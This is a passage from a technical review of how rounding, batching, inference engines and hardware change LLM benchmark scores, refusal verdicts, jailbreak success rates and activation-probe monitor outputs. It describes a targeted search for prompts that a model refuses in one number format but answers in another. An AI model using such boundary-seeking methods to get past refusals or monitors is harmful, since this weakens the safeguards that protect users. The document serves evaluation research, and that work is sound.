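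FP32 removed nearly all the variation in scores but not all the variation in text. On the hardest programming questions, 24 percent of the first model's FP32 answers differed among the 12 configurations, while the standard deviation of its score was only 0.42 points. FP16 helped less, although its rounding errors are about an eighth as large as BF16's. On MATH500, the first model's answers began to differ after 395 tokens on average in FP16, compared with 65 in BF16. But many of its answers are much longer than that, and 86 percent still diverged. FP16 clearly reduced the variation in scores for the ordinary models but did not do so consistently for the reasoning models.

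Yuan and colleagues also tested sampling at a temperature of 0.7. They averaged each configuration's AIME'24 score over 16 or 64 runs and compared six configurations. For the first model in BF16, the standard deviation between configurations was 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 with 64. They attribute most of this variation to limited precision, but the random draws could explain it just as well. Independent draws can produce a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√(30 × 16), or 2.3 points, with 16 runs, and up to 1.1 points with 64. With 64 runs, the FP32 scores varied more than the BF16 scores, which would be odd if rounding were the main cause.

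### Why long answers diverge

The difference between reasoning and ordinary models arises partly because reasoning models produce longer outputs. If the chance of a changed token at each step is q, two runs diverge within T tokens with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ. When q is 1 percent, the probability of divergence is 18 percent within 20 tokens and 63 percent within 100, and the runs almost certainly diverge within 1,000. Keeping the probability of divergence at 1 percent for a 1,000-token answer would require a q of about 1 in 100,000.

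The formula unrealistically assumes the same q at every step of every answer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500 in BF16, Yuan and colleagues found that the first difference came after 38 tokens on average. If the chance of divergence were 1 in 38 at every step, more than 99 percent of 200-token answers would diverge. But 22 percent of the model's answers were identical in all 12 configurations. Some questions evidently lead to many more near-ties than others. This variation makes divergence rarer than the formula predicts from the average q, and may be one reason Cooper and colleagues overestimated divergence with the same formula.

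In their own BF16 tests, 31 to 100 percent of answers differed between at least two of three GPU types. The lowest figure was for Llama-3.2-3B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On the same set, the text of a DeepSeek reasoning model's answers differed for every question.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, studied what determines q. They ran each test prompt 50 times among other prompts and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step for as long as the texts matched. They used four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei Ascend 910 AI chip. About 90 percent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and about 1 percent varied by 5 points or more. The large variations were mainly in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

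The reason lies in how the engine turns scores into probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible and the gap between their scores changes by a small amount d, the probability p of the first token changes by about:

p · (1 − p) · d

When d is 0.125, a probability of 50 percent changes by about 3 percentage points, while a probability of 99 percent changes by only 0.12 percentage points. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores themselves varied by similar amounts regardless of the token's probability.

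The variation was also similar across all four models and all four chips, and across versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' results vary more because those models write longer answers or are less sure of the next word, not because their arithmetic is noisier. An evaluator could therefore estimate a model's sensitivity from a single run by counting the tokens for which another token was almost as likely.

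Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found slightly less. But the studies measured different things. At a given batch size, Fu and colleagues changed the neighbouring prompts, whereas Yuan and colleagues changed the number and type of GPUs. Neither study supports a general rule that large or small batches are more reproducible.

### How many changed texts change the score

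*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured changes in text and in scores on the same questions. One experiment changed only the attention backend, the set of kernels an engine uses for the attention step. It ran 256 GSM8K questions in vLLM with FlashAttention and FlashInfer, two backends that carry out the same operation in different ways. Switching between them changed 52 to 55 percent of the texts for Qwen3-8B, 43 percent for Mistral-7B and 39 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. When Verma reran Qwen3-8B with the same backend, fewer than 1 percent of the texts changed.

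With enough room to finish its answers, Qwen3-8B scored 90.2 percent with FlashAttention and 92.6 percent with FlashInfer. The gap is six questions, and Verma does not treat it as evidence that one backend is better.

In a second experiment, Verma switched prefix caching on and off and recorded how the marks changed on five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions. The figures are averages over the five sets, as percentages of all questions.

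| Model | Text changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

Caching changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's texts but only about 3% of its marks, and those changes in marks almost cancelled out. Depending on the model, between 1 in 16 and 1 in 9 changed texts received a different mark. No change in score was larger than the normal variation between the five sets of questions.

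GSM8K is a favourable case for reproducing scores, because current models solve most of its problems easily and can reach the right number in many ways. On a test where the model is often close to failing, a change in the output text should more often change whether the answer is marked correct.

A benchmark score can also stay the same when a model's answer changes. *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines diffusion language models, which fill in a masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On one multiple-choice question whose correct answer was A, the model chose D with 8-bit integers and C in BF16 and FP16, so it was marked wrong in all three formats.

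Scores on programming tests varied more. For the model LLaDA, the standard deviation of scores across GPUs was at most 0.2 points on three sets of multiple-choice questions, but 2.2 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A program usually has to be correct throughout to pass its tests, so there are more places where a small change can affect the result.

### Six programs, one checkpoint

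Switching inference engines can change a score much more than switching kernels within an engine. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) against a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. It tested five models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, factual questions and programming problems.

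To keep everything else the same, Pape and colleagues ran all six engines in one container on one H100, with FP16 weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time. They also applied the chat template themselves so that every engine would receive the same prompt. They then repeated the GSM8K test for two of the models on an L40, a GPU from a different generation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

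| Program | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: H100 | L40 | Llama 3.1 8B: H100 | L40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 78.01 | 84.23 | 83.93 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 78.24 | 84.15 | 84.00 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 73.31 | 84.53 | 84.76 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 61.71 | 74.30 | 73.31 |
| SGLang | 78.24 | 78.92 | 84.23 | 83.62 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 78.54 | 83.85 | 84.08 |

The DeepSeek model's scores had the largest spread in the study, at 16.6 points on the H100 and 17.2 points on the L40. Changing the GPU while keeping the same program never moved a score by more than 1 point.

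The DeepSeek model's scores on four of the six programs were within 0.23 points of each other. Its score on Ollama was the furthest from these, followed by its score on LMDeploy. Ollama and the transformers library gave different answers to more than 360 of the 1,319 questions. On a jailbreak test, the same model's attack success rate differed by 8.9 points depending on the program used.

### Hidden defaults

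Pape and colleagues traced the largest gaps to two default settings that have nothing to do with rounding.

The first added a second start token to the prompt. Many models expect a special token at the start of the text, and their chat templates supply it. Ollama added another one even when Pape and colleagues told it not to change the prompt, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. Removing the extra token raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 7.35 points in Ollama and 4.70 in LMDeploy, and raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 8.34 points in Ollama.

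The second was a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to be chosen again. Ollama applied a penalty of 1.1 by default. This can reduce repetition in a chatbot's replies, but solving a mathematics problem requires writing the same numbers many times. Switching the penalty off by setting it to 1.0 raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points.

The scores suggest that the two defaults together explain the gap, although Pape and colleagues corrected one at a time and so did not show this directly. Without the penalty, Ollama scored 73.54 percent, the same as LMDeploy, which added the extra token but applied no penalty. Without the extra token, LMDeploy scored 78.24 percent, the same as llama.cpp and SGLang.

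An evaluator who saw only the final scores could easily blame the hardware for such differences. The date in Llama 3.2's chat template was especially misleading. It changed Cooper and colleagues' prompts at midnight, which produced differences between runs on a single GPU as well as between GPUs, and it affected results from their reproducible kernels as much as those from ordinary ones. The Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested had no date in their templates and showed no such effect. The Llama 3.1 prompts that Yuan and colleagues used also contain a date, but it is always 26 July 2024. Comparing the token IDs given to the model would reveal both a changed date and an extra start token.

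Settings outside the engine can affect scores even more. Qwen3-8B scored 51.6 percent on GSM8K when Verma limited it to 256 tokens per answer, because 59 percent of its answers hit the limit. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.2 percent. In another test, Verma used three rules to find the final number in the same texts, and the scores ranged from 54.6 to 90.4 percent.

### Numerical drift between engines

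Even with the same prompts and settings, the engines round differently. Pape and colleagues switched off individual optimisations to see how much each affected the scores. No optimisation consistently raised or lowered them. Disabling prefix caching raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. Disabling CUDA graphs, which let a GPU replay a recorded series of operations, changed GPQA scores by up to 1.52 points in either direction.

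One cause in LMDeploy was a race condition between threads. In FP16, two tokens can have exactly the same score. When they do, PyTorch always picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picked whichever one its parallel search happened to return. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points but raised its GSM8K score slightly.

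A 3.54-point change on GPQA is a net change of seven questions out of 198. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, the same optimisations changed no score by much more than 1 point.

Numerical drift is easiest to see in Qwen3 4B, because its chat template uses no start token and removing the repetition penalty did not change its score. Its scores varied by up to 4.1 points across the six programs on GPQA, but by only 0.4 points on GSM8K.

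Drift of this size can change a ranking when two models have close scores. With the transformers library, Qwen3 4B scored 35.86 percent on GPQA and the DeepSeek model 33.33 percent. With LMDeploy, Qwen3 4B scored 35.35 percent and the DeepSeek model 35.86 percent, one question ahead. Pape and colleagues report a change from the reference order in only this one of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, mainly because most of the models' scores were far apart.

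These comparisons used GPUs or similar AI chips. They do not measure how much a score changes when an evaluator runs the whole model on an ordinary processor and switches from an Intel or AMD chip to an ARM chip, or from one operating system to another. The causes of rounding differences on ordinary processors suggest that some generated texts would change, but the GPU results cannot be used to estimate how much the scores would change.

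### Agents and the machines they work on

The host computer matters much more when the test gives the model a computer to use. In an agentic test, the model writes code, installs software and runs commands, then uses the output to decide what to do next. If the machine is short of memory or too slow to finish within the time limit, the model can fail a task it would otherwise have solved.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous computing resources, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The leading models on such benchmarks are often only a few points apart.

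Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0. Its developers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. This makes scores easier to compare, but only between evaluators who provide the specified resources.

Agents' scores vary from run to run even on the same infrastructure. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They used three models, each with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools). The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

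If some tasks always gave the same result and the rest were independent coin tosses, about 225 of the 500 tasks would have to be coin tosses to produce a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Rounding probably contributes to this variation, since an agent writes thousands of tokens and one different command can lead to a different solution. But timeouts and other changes in the environment can have the same effect, and the total variation is not enough to determine how much each cause contributes.

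Infrastructure can also change which tasks count towards the score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure difficulties. A model that solved 334 of those 477 problems would score 70 percent. Its score on the full set could be from 66.8 to 71.4 percent, depending on how many of the 23 missing problems it solved.

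## Experiments on refusals, jailbreaks and safety monitors

Safety tests usually lack the answer key that most benchmarks in the previous section have, so a flip can come from a change in either the model's answer or the judge's assessment of it. When researchers ran the same prompts twice with greedy decoding in one engine, results flipped on between 0 and about 6 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the setup.

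### Changing the batch size

Kadadekar ran four studies to test whether changing the number of requests in a batch can turn a refusal into compliance. The first collected 31,410 scored answers from three Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions that invite a biased answer. Questions about general knowledge, science and common misconceptions served as a control, because a batch change that affects every kind of answer equally is not specifically a safety problem.

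Labels changed on 0.51 percent of the safety items and 0.14 percent of the capability items. In a smaller repeat with a more sensitive set of prompts, the rates were 1.68 and 0.42 percent. By these counts, refusals were three to four times as fragile as other answers, but most of that difference may be scoring error. The manual review described earlier rejected 46 of 63 apparent changes, and Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16 percent, close to the uncorrected capability rate. Many of the capability questions are multiple choice, so a scoring program is less likely to mislabel the answers. The correction depends on a single reviewer, whose decisions nobody else checked.

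The second study covered 15 models and 127,224 records. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so the first study's pattern did not hold in general. Flip rates varied far more between models, from 0 to 2.39 percent, than between types of prompt. The type of safety training a model had received did not predict its flip rate. The rate did correlate with how often the model's text changed (0.909), and Kadadekar suggests using text changes as a low-effort way to find fragile models. But part of the correlation could come from the scoring. A program labelled the answers by searching for set phrases, so the more often a model reworded its answers, the more chances there were for new wording to be mislabelled as new behaviour.

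### Neighbouring requests and the kernel test

The third study kept the batch size at eight and changed which other requests were in the batch. Based on Cankaya's tests, the content of those other requests should have no effect. Kadadekar found no overall effect in 14,250 records, but the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points, a threshold higher than any flip rate in the second study. Kadadekar could also confirm shared processing for only 22.1 percent of the requests meant to run together.

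Of the 31 flips in this study that made an answer safer or less safe, 28 made it less safe. That would almost never happen by chance if the flips were independent and both directions equally likely, but the three conditions used the same prompts, so one sensitive prompt could count three times. In the second study, by contrast, about twice as many flips were towards refusal as towards compliance. Together, the two studies give no reason to expect that batching generally makes models less safe.

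In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause by running 55 items whose labels had changed in the first study on an H100 with vLLM, once with the standard kernels and once with batch-invariant ones. With the standard kernels, 25 texts and 22 labels changed, but no text changed with the batch-invariant kernels. The model, prompts, engine and GPU were the same in both runs, so the standard kernels' dependence on the batch must have caused these changes.

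The other 33 items kept their labels even with the standard kernels, and 7 of the 22 flips went in the opposite direction from the original ones. A list of items that flipped in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to which items will flip in the next. All four studies used small models, mostly with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the kernel test covered only one engine version on one type of GPU.

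### Running the same test again

Kadadekar changed the batch deliberately, but flips also appear when an evaluator just repeats a test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, a study of disguised requests, such as those with Cyrillic characters in place of similar-looking Latin letters. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test set and 100 harmless requests on matching themes, using greedy decoding in batches of eight.

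When Zhang and colleagues repeated a run, only 12 to 58 percent of the answers were identical byte for byte, but just 1.0 to 4.3 percent of the refusal verdicts flipped. They summarise each model by its harm gap, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Over four to eight runs per model, the gap moved by 1 to 6 percentage points. They attribute the changes to batches that altered the order in which numbers were added, and note that the flips nearly cancelled out.

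Over many repeat runs with the same setup, as many flips should go one way as the other, because the runs are interchangeable. The near-cancellation in repeat runs doesn't guarantee that flips will cancel between two evaluators with different equipment. One engine or GPU type might consistently produce more refusals, just as a change of math library consistently shifted the measured thickness of some brain regions.

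*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) reports a larger test with 876 harmful requests and four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times with greedy decoding and five times at each of three higher temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of requests that received more than one label in five runs, and the percentage for which all five greedy answers were identical.

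| Model | Mixed labels, greedy | Mixed labels, temperature 1 | Identical text, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 | Not measured |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 | Not measured |

Five runs have more chances to disagree than two, so these rates are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues. A conversion is possible because Larsen also reports how large the majority was on average. If four of the five labels agree, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs disagree. If three agree and the other two share a different label, 6 of the 10 pairs disagree. When every mixed result is one of these two kinds:

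disagreement between two runs = 0.2 × share of requests with mixed labels + average share of minority labels

For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 0.2 × 5.1 + 1.5, or about 2.5 percent. The same calculation gives 2.4 percent for Gemma, 4.6 percent for Qwen 2.5 and 5.7 percent for Qwen3. These rates are similar to the 1.0 to 4.3 percent that Zhang and colleagues found, and slightly higher rates are plausible because Larsen's judge chose among three labels.

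Greedy decoding made the labels steadier than sampling did, but the size of the effect depended on the model. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 multiplied the share of mixed labels by 4.6 for Llama and by only 1.5 for Qwen3. Repeated runs of a single prompt can still differ under greedy decoding. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak test that repeated each prompt 49 times with a sampler that could pick only the top token. Each attack should have succeeded either every time or never, but some succeeded only part of the time, possibly because the software had split the model across several GPUs.

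### Flips that come from the judge

Larsen separated flips caused by the judge from those caused by the model by checking whether the judge gave different labels to identical text. The model cannot cause such differences. Llama gave the same text in all five greedy runs for 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to only 1 of them. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text in all five runs for 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of them.

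The judge therefore caused at least 9 of the 81 flips that Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5. The true number could be much higher, because if the judge was just as inconsistent on the other 722 requests, it alone would have produced about 51 mixed labels. The same calculation for Llama gives only 1 or 2 out of roughly 45. Llama's identical answers may mostly have been short refusals, which are hard to misread, so the estimate for its longer answers is less reliable.

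Larsen's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1, so its inconsistency probably comes more from sampling than from rounding. A judge's verdicts can also change between runs at temperature 0. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), several models repeatedly judged which of two answers was safer. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 percent of its verdicts between runs, while one Mistral model changed none. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured a flip rate of 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. All of GPT-4.1-mini's flips came from 7 of the 29 questions, and its flip rate on one of them was 50 percent.

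These judges ran on their developers' servers, where a user cannot control the batch. Their flip rates are as high as those in the repeated refusal tests, so an evaluator who finds that 4 percent of verdicts differ between two runs cannot assume that the tested model caused the difference. The evaluator can measure how much of it the judge can produce alone by having the judge label one saved set of answers twice.

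A judge can also give consistent results that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues tried a judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks, and it reported success for 61 to 70 percent of the answers to ordinary, harmless requests. It was in effect detecting any answer that was not a refusal. Two evaluators using it on different computers might get the same attack success rate, but that rate would not measure how often the attacks produced harmful answers.

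### One jailbreak test in six programs

Pape and colleagues also ran JailbreakBench in their comparison of inference engines, with the same controls as before. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, averaged over twelve seeds, with the variation between seeds.

| Program | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 51.8 ± 1.1 | 2.0 ± 0 |
| transformers | 48.9 ± 0.8 | 2.0 ± 0 |
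| llama.cpp | 48.2 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 0 |
| LMDeploy | 47.3 ± 0.7 | 2.0 ± 0 |
| SGLang | 47.1 ± 1.3 | 2.0 ± 0 |
| Ollama | 42.9 ± 0.3 | 2.0 ± 0 |

The DeepSeek model's rate differed by 8.9 percentage points between vLLM and Ollama. If the test used all 100 of JailbreakBench's harmful requests, that is a net difference of about nine requests. Llama's rate was the same in every program.

Rounding may explain only part of the gap. On other tests, the default settings of Ollama and LMDeploy changed the DeepSeek model's prompts or token choices. Pape and colleagues traced the effects of those defaults only on GSM8K and GPQA, so their contribution here is unknown. Ollama's lower rate also doesn't show that it makes the model safer. The same defaults made the model worse at mathematics, and a less capable answer to a harmful request may look less harmful to a judge.

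Leaving out Ollama and LMDeploy reduces the gap to 4.7 points, between vLLM and SGLang. On GSM8K, vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and transformers scored within 0.23 points of one another. But the jailbreak test is much smaller than GSM8K, so 4.7 points is about five requests, while 0.23 points on GSM8K is three questions.

The variation between seeds suggests that the judge also contributed to the differences. The seed should make no difference under greedy decoding, and the DeepSeek model's GSM8K scores were the same for all twelve seeds within each program. But its jailbreak scores varied, as did its scores on a test of factual questions that evaluators normally grade with a language model. A judge that labels the same answer differently between runs would produce this pattern.

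### Monitors that read activations

Some developers monitor a model by examining its activations, the numbers it calculates internally, as well as its answers. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise something in these numbers, such as deception or a harmful request. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested whether a probe trained under one computing setup gives the same classifications under another. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then changed the batch size and number format. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or genuine, so the results apply to safety monitors only by analogy.

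Changing the batch size in BF16 flipped 0.14 percent of the verdicts from probes that read the end of the prompt. It changed the model's first generated token for 2.1 percent of the prompts, 15 times as often. A probe has only two possible verdicts, and their scores are usually far apart. The model's first token comes from more than 100,000 candidates, and the top two scores are often close. In FP32, changing the batch size altered none of the recorded tokens and none of 201,960 probe verdicts.

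Verdicts from probes that read the model's answer flip more often. The next table gives the percentage of verdicts that flipped across all changes of batch size and format. It separates examples by whether the tokens Khatri compared in the two answers matched.

| Where the probe reads | Tokens matched | Tokens differed | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 5th generated token | 0.12 | 3.75 | 0.87 |
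| 10th generated token | 0.13 | 7.48 | 1.64 |
| 20th generated token | 0.15 | 12.87 | 2.76 |

The flip rate stays near 0.1 percent as long as the two answers match, but it is much higher once they differ, because the probe then receives different text. A developer who wants consistent verdicts would therefore gain more from making the text reproducible than from improving the probe.

Most of these flips did not show up in the probes' accuracy. At the 20th token, 2.76 percent of the verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points on average. The flips were almost evenly divided, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than these because they must handle harder cases while raising few false alarms.

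The number format also made a large difference. After a change of batch size, 25 percent of the BF16 answers differed by the 20th token, compared with 3.6 percent in FP16. This may be one reason why Kadadekar, who used FP16, found fewer flips than Zhang and colleagues, who used each model's original format, BF16 in this case. But FP16 does not suit every model. Gemma 3 4B produces internal values above 65,504, the largest number FP16 can hold, and most of the activations Khatri recorded for it in FP16 were invalid.

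### Why a refusal should be steadier than a long answer

The first few words of a model's response often determine whether it refuses. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the first generated token as the one that determines this. If this is right, rounding can change whether the model refuses only when a refusal and an answer are almost equally likely at that token. Near-ties at later tokens may change the wording of a refusal but would not turn it into an answer. In a long mathematical solution, by contrast, a different choice at any of several hundred tokens could lead to a wrong answer.

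In Khatri's BF16 measurements, 2.1 percent of the answers differed at the first token and 25 percent by the 20th. A constant risk of 1.4 percent per token would also reach 25 percent by the 20th token, so the first token was no steadier than the others. A verdict that depends only on the first token is steadier than a longer answer because it has only one chance to change. However, Khatri's prompts were reviews, messages and general questions, and the opening of a firm refusal may be much less likely to change.

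The clearest support comes from running Llama 3.1 8B in Ollama. The model's GSM8K score was about 10 points lower there than in the transformers library, partly because of Ollama's defaults, but its attack success rate stayed at 2.0 percent. Both tests used the same weights and the same two programs, so the refusals withstood a change of software that made many of the mathematical solutions wrong.

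The DeepSeek model's results also fit the explanation. It is a reasoning model, so its decision can depend on hundreds of earlier tokens, and its attack success rate varied between programs. But it also complied with about half of the requests, compared with Llama's 2 percent, so it may have had many more borderline cases. The comparison doesn't show how much of the variation came from those cases and how much came from the longer text.

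Repeated runs provide less support for the idea that refusals are steadier than long answers. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, 1.0 to 4.3 percent of refusal verdicts flipped. When Verma switched prefix caching on and off, the marks changed on 2.2 to 4.9 percent of GSM8K questions, which is only slightly more. The two studies used different models and different kinds of disturbance, and GSM8K is an unusually stable test, but the ranges overlap too much to show that refusals are always steadier.

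### Requests near the boundary

The position of the decision matters less if the model has no strong tendency to either refuse or comply with the request. Larsen used keywords to sort the harmful requests by topic. For each request, Larsen counted the labels over 20 runs at four temperatures and called the result unstable if fewer than 16 labels agreed. Results were unstable for 89.3 percent of the 112 requests involving copyright, 22 percent of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm.

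A test's flip rate therefore depends partly on which requests its designers include. Reproducing song lyrics and giving instructions for a cyberattack can both count as harmful answers, but a flip on the lyrics usually matters less. Two evaluators with similar flip rates could have very different problems, depending on which items flipped.

The number of possible labels also affects how often results vary between runs. For Larsen's four models, an average of 24.9 percent of requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. Counting partial compliance as compliance reduced this to 17.8 percent, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4 percent, less than half the original rate.

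Attack prompts can lie especially close to the boundary. Wang and colleagues searched for prompts that a model would refuse in BF16 but answer in FP16, and found them for 68 to 96 percent of 50 harmful requests, depending on the model. Random searches on two of the models found them for at most 2 percent of the requests. Such prompts are evidently rare among those not chosen for this purpose, but a targeted search can usually find them. An ordinary attack search that considered only FP16 also found them for 8 percent of the requests on one model and 50 percent on another. Some attacks that evaluators optimise on one setup will therefore probably fail on another.

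It is uncertain how far these results apply to the largest models. The refusal experiments used models with at most 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether models with 70 billion or more behave the same way. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the commercial judges, changed some of its verdicts at temperature 0, which is indirect evidence that the results extend to larger models. *Safer or Luckier?* found no clear relationship between a judge's size and its consistency.

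## How large a gap between two evaluators rounding can explain

In the refusal experiments, repeating a test changed up to about 6 percent of the verdicts. The effect on the overall score depends on the number of test items and on whether changes in opposite directions cancel out.

### From flips to a gap in scores

Give each item the value +1 if only the second run produced a harmful answer, −1 if only the first did, and 0 if the verdicts agree. The gap between the two scores is the average of these values. Suppose a share d of n items flips, independently and with equal chances in each direction. The expected gap is then zero, and its standard deviation is:

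√(d / n)

The formula works because flips in opposite directions cancel, so k flips typically leave a net change of about √k items. In a 200-item test where 2 percent of verdicts flip, the 4 flips typically leave a net change of 2 items, or 1 percentage point. The table gives the standard deviation of the gap, in percentage points, for other cases. About 95 percent of gaps should be smaller than twice these values.

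| Flip rate | 100 items | 400 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 percent | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 percent | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The two evaluators who found 48 and 51 harmful answers to the same 400 requests were 0.75 percentage points apart. At a flip rate of 2 percent, this gap is about one standard deviation, so rounding alone could easily explain it.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *When LLMs get significantly worse* and provide data to check it. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark items with vLLM on eight H100 GPUs, then made four changes that would not affect the answers if the arithmetic were exact.

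| Change | Items flipped (%) | Predicted standard deviation (points) | Observed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same command again | 1.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| transformers library instead of vLLM | 2.76 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100 | 2.73 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

On the A100s, roughly 690 marks changed, but the net change was about 35. All four gaps are within one and a half standard deviations of zero. Scores changed more on smaller tests, as the formula predicts. On one component of the set, the A100 score was 0.53 points higher.

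### A gap too large for rounding

In the main experiment by Pape and colleagues, the largest gap between two programs was 16.6 points, for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. Ollama and the transformers library gave different answers to about 361 of the 1,319 questions. Some of those pairs were probably two different wrong answers, so at most about 361 answers changed between right and wrong. If each change was equally likely to raise or lower the score, the standard deviation of the gap would be at most √361 = 19 questions, or 1.4 points.

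The observed gap was 219 questions, more than 11 standard deviations. Even if all 361 disagreements were flips, 290 must have gone from right to wrong and 71 from wrong to right. An evaluator could have concluded from these counts alone that something systematic was lowering the score, before finding the extra start token and the repetition penalty that Ollama applied by default.

The calculation is less decisive for the jailbreak test, where the same model's attack success rate was 4.7 points higher in vLLM than in SGLang. If the test had 100 requests and 5 percent of the verdicts flipped, the gap would be about two standard deviations. If 22 percent flipped, it would be about one. Without the number of flips, nobody can tell whether rounding alone could explain the gap.

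### When flips favour one direction

If a share q of the flips goes in the more common direction, the expected gap is no longer zero:

expected gap = d · (2q − 1)

This part of the gap does not shrink as the test gets longer. If 2 percent of verdicts flip and 90 percent of those flips go the same way, the expected gap is 1.6 points whether the test has 200 items or 20,000. But the gap can never exceed d, because each flip changes the count by one, so two evaluators whose verdicts differ on 2 percent of items can be at most 2 points apart.

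The evidence is mixed on whether flips favour one direction. In the four comparisons by Kübler and colleagues, the flips nearly cancelled. In the 15-model study by Kadadekar, 159 flips went towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. If flips were independent and equally likely in either direction, a difference of 78 would be five standard deviations from zero. In the study that varied the neighbouring requests, 28 of 31 flips went towards unsafe answers, and Kadadekar gives a 95 percent interval of 75 to 97 percent for that share. A third set of flips, from the first study, was closer to even, with 26 towards unsafe answers and 18 towards safe ones after corrections to the scoring program.

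Flips on the same prompt are not independent, so these calculations overstate the evidence for a preferred direction. The imbalances also had little effect on the scores because flips were rare. A net change of 25 verdicts is small in a study with 14,250 records. But the assumption that flips are equally likely in both directions is safe only for repeated runs on one inference stack, so evaluators comparing two different stacks need to test it.

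The flip rate alone cannot show whether a model's behaviour has shifted. Kübler and colleagues compared two ways of running Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit numbers. Using them in the attention step, including its stored results for earlier tokens, flipped 9.0 percent of the marks and lowered the score by 0.79 points, a drop far larger than chance would explain. A compressed version of the model flipped almost as many marks, 8.7 percent, but scored 0.04 points higher than the original.

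### A paired test for two sets of verdicts

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. It ignores every item on which the two runs agree and asks whether the remaining flips are split too unevenly to be chance. With b flips in one direction and c in the other, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

If both directions are equally likely, a value above 3.84 occurs about 5 percent of the time. When there are few flips, an evaluator can calculate the probability exactly, as for b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

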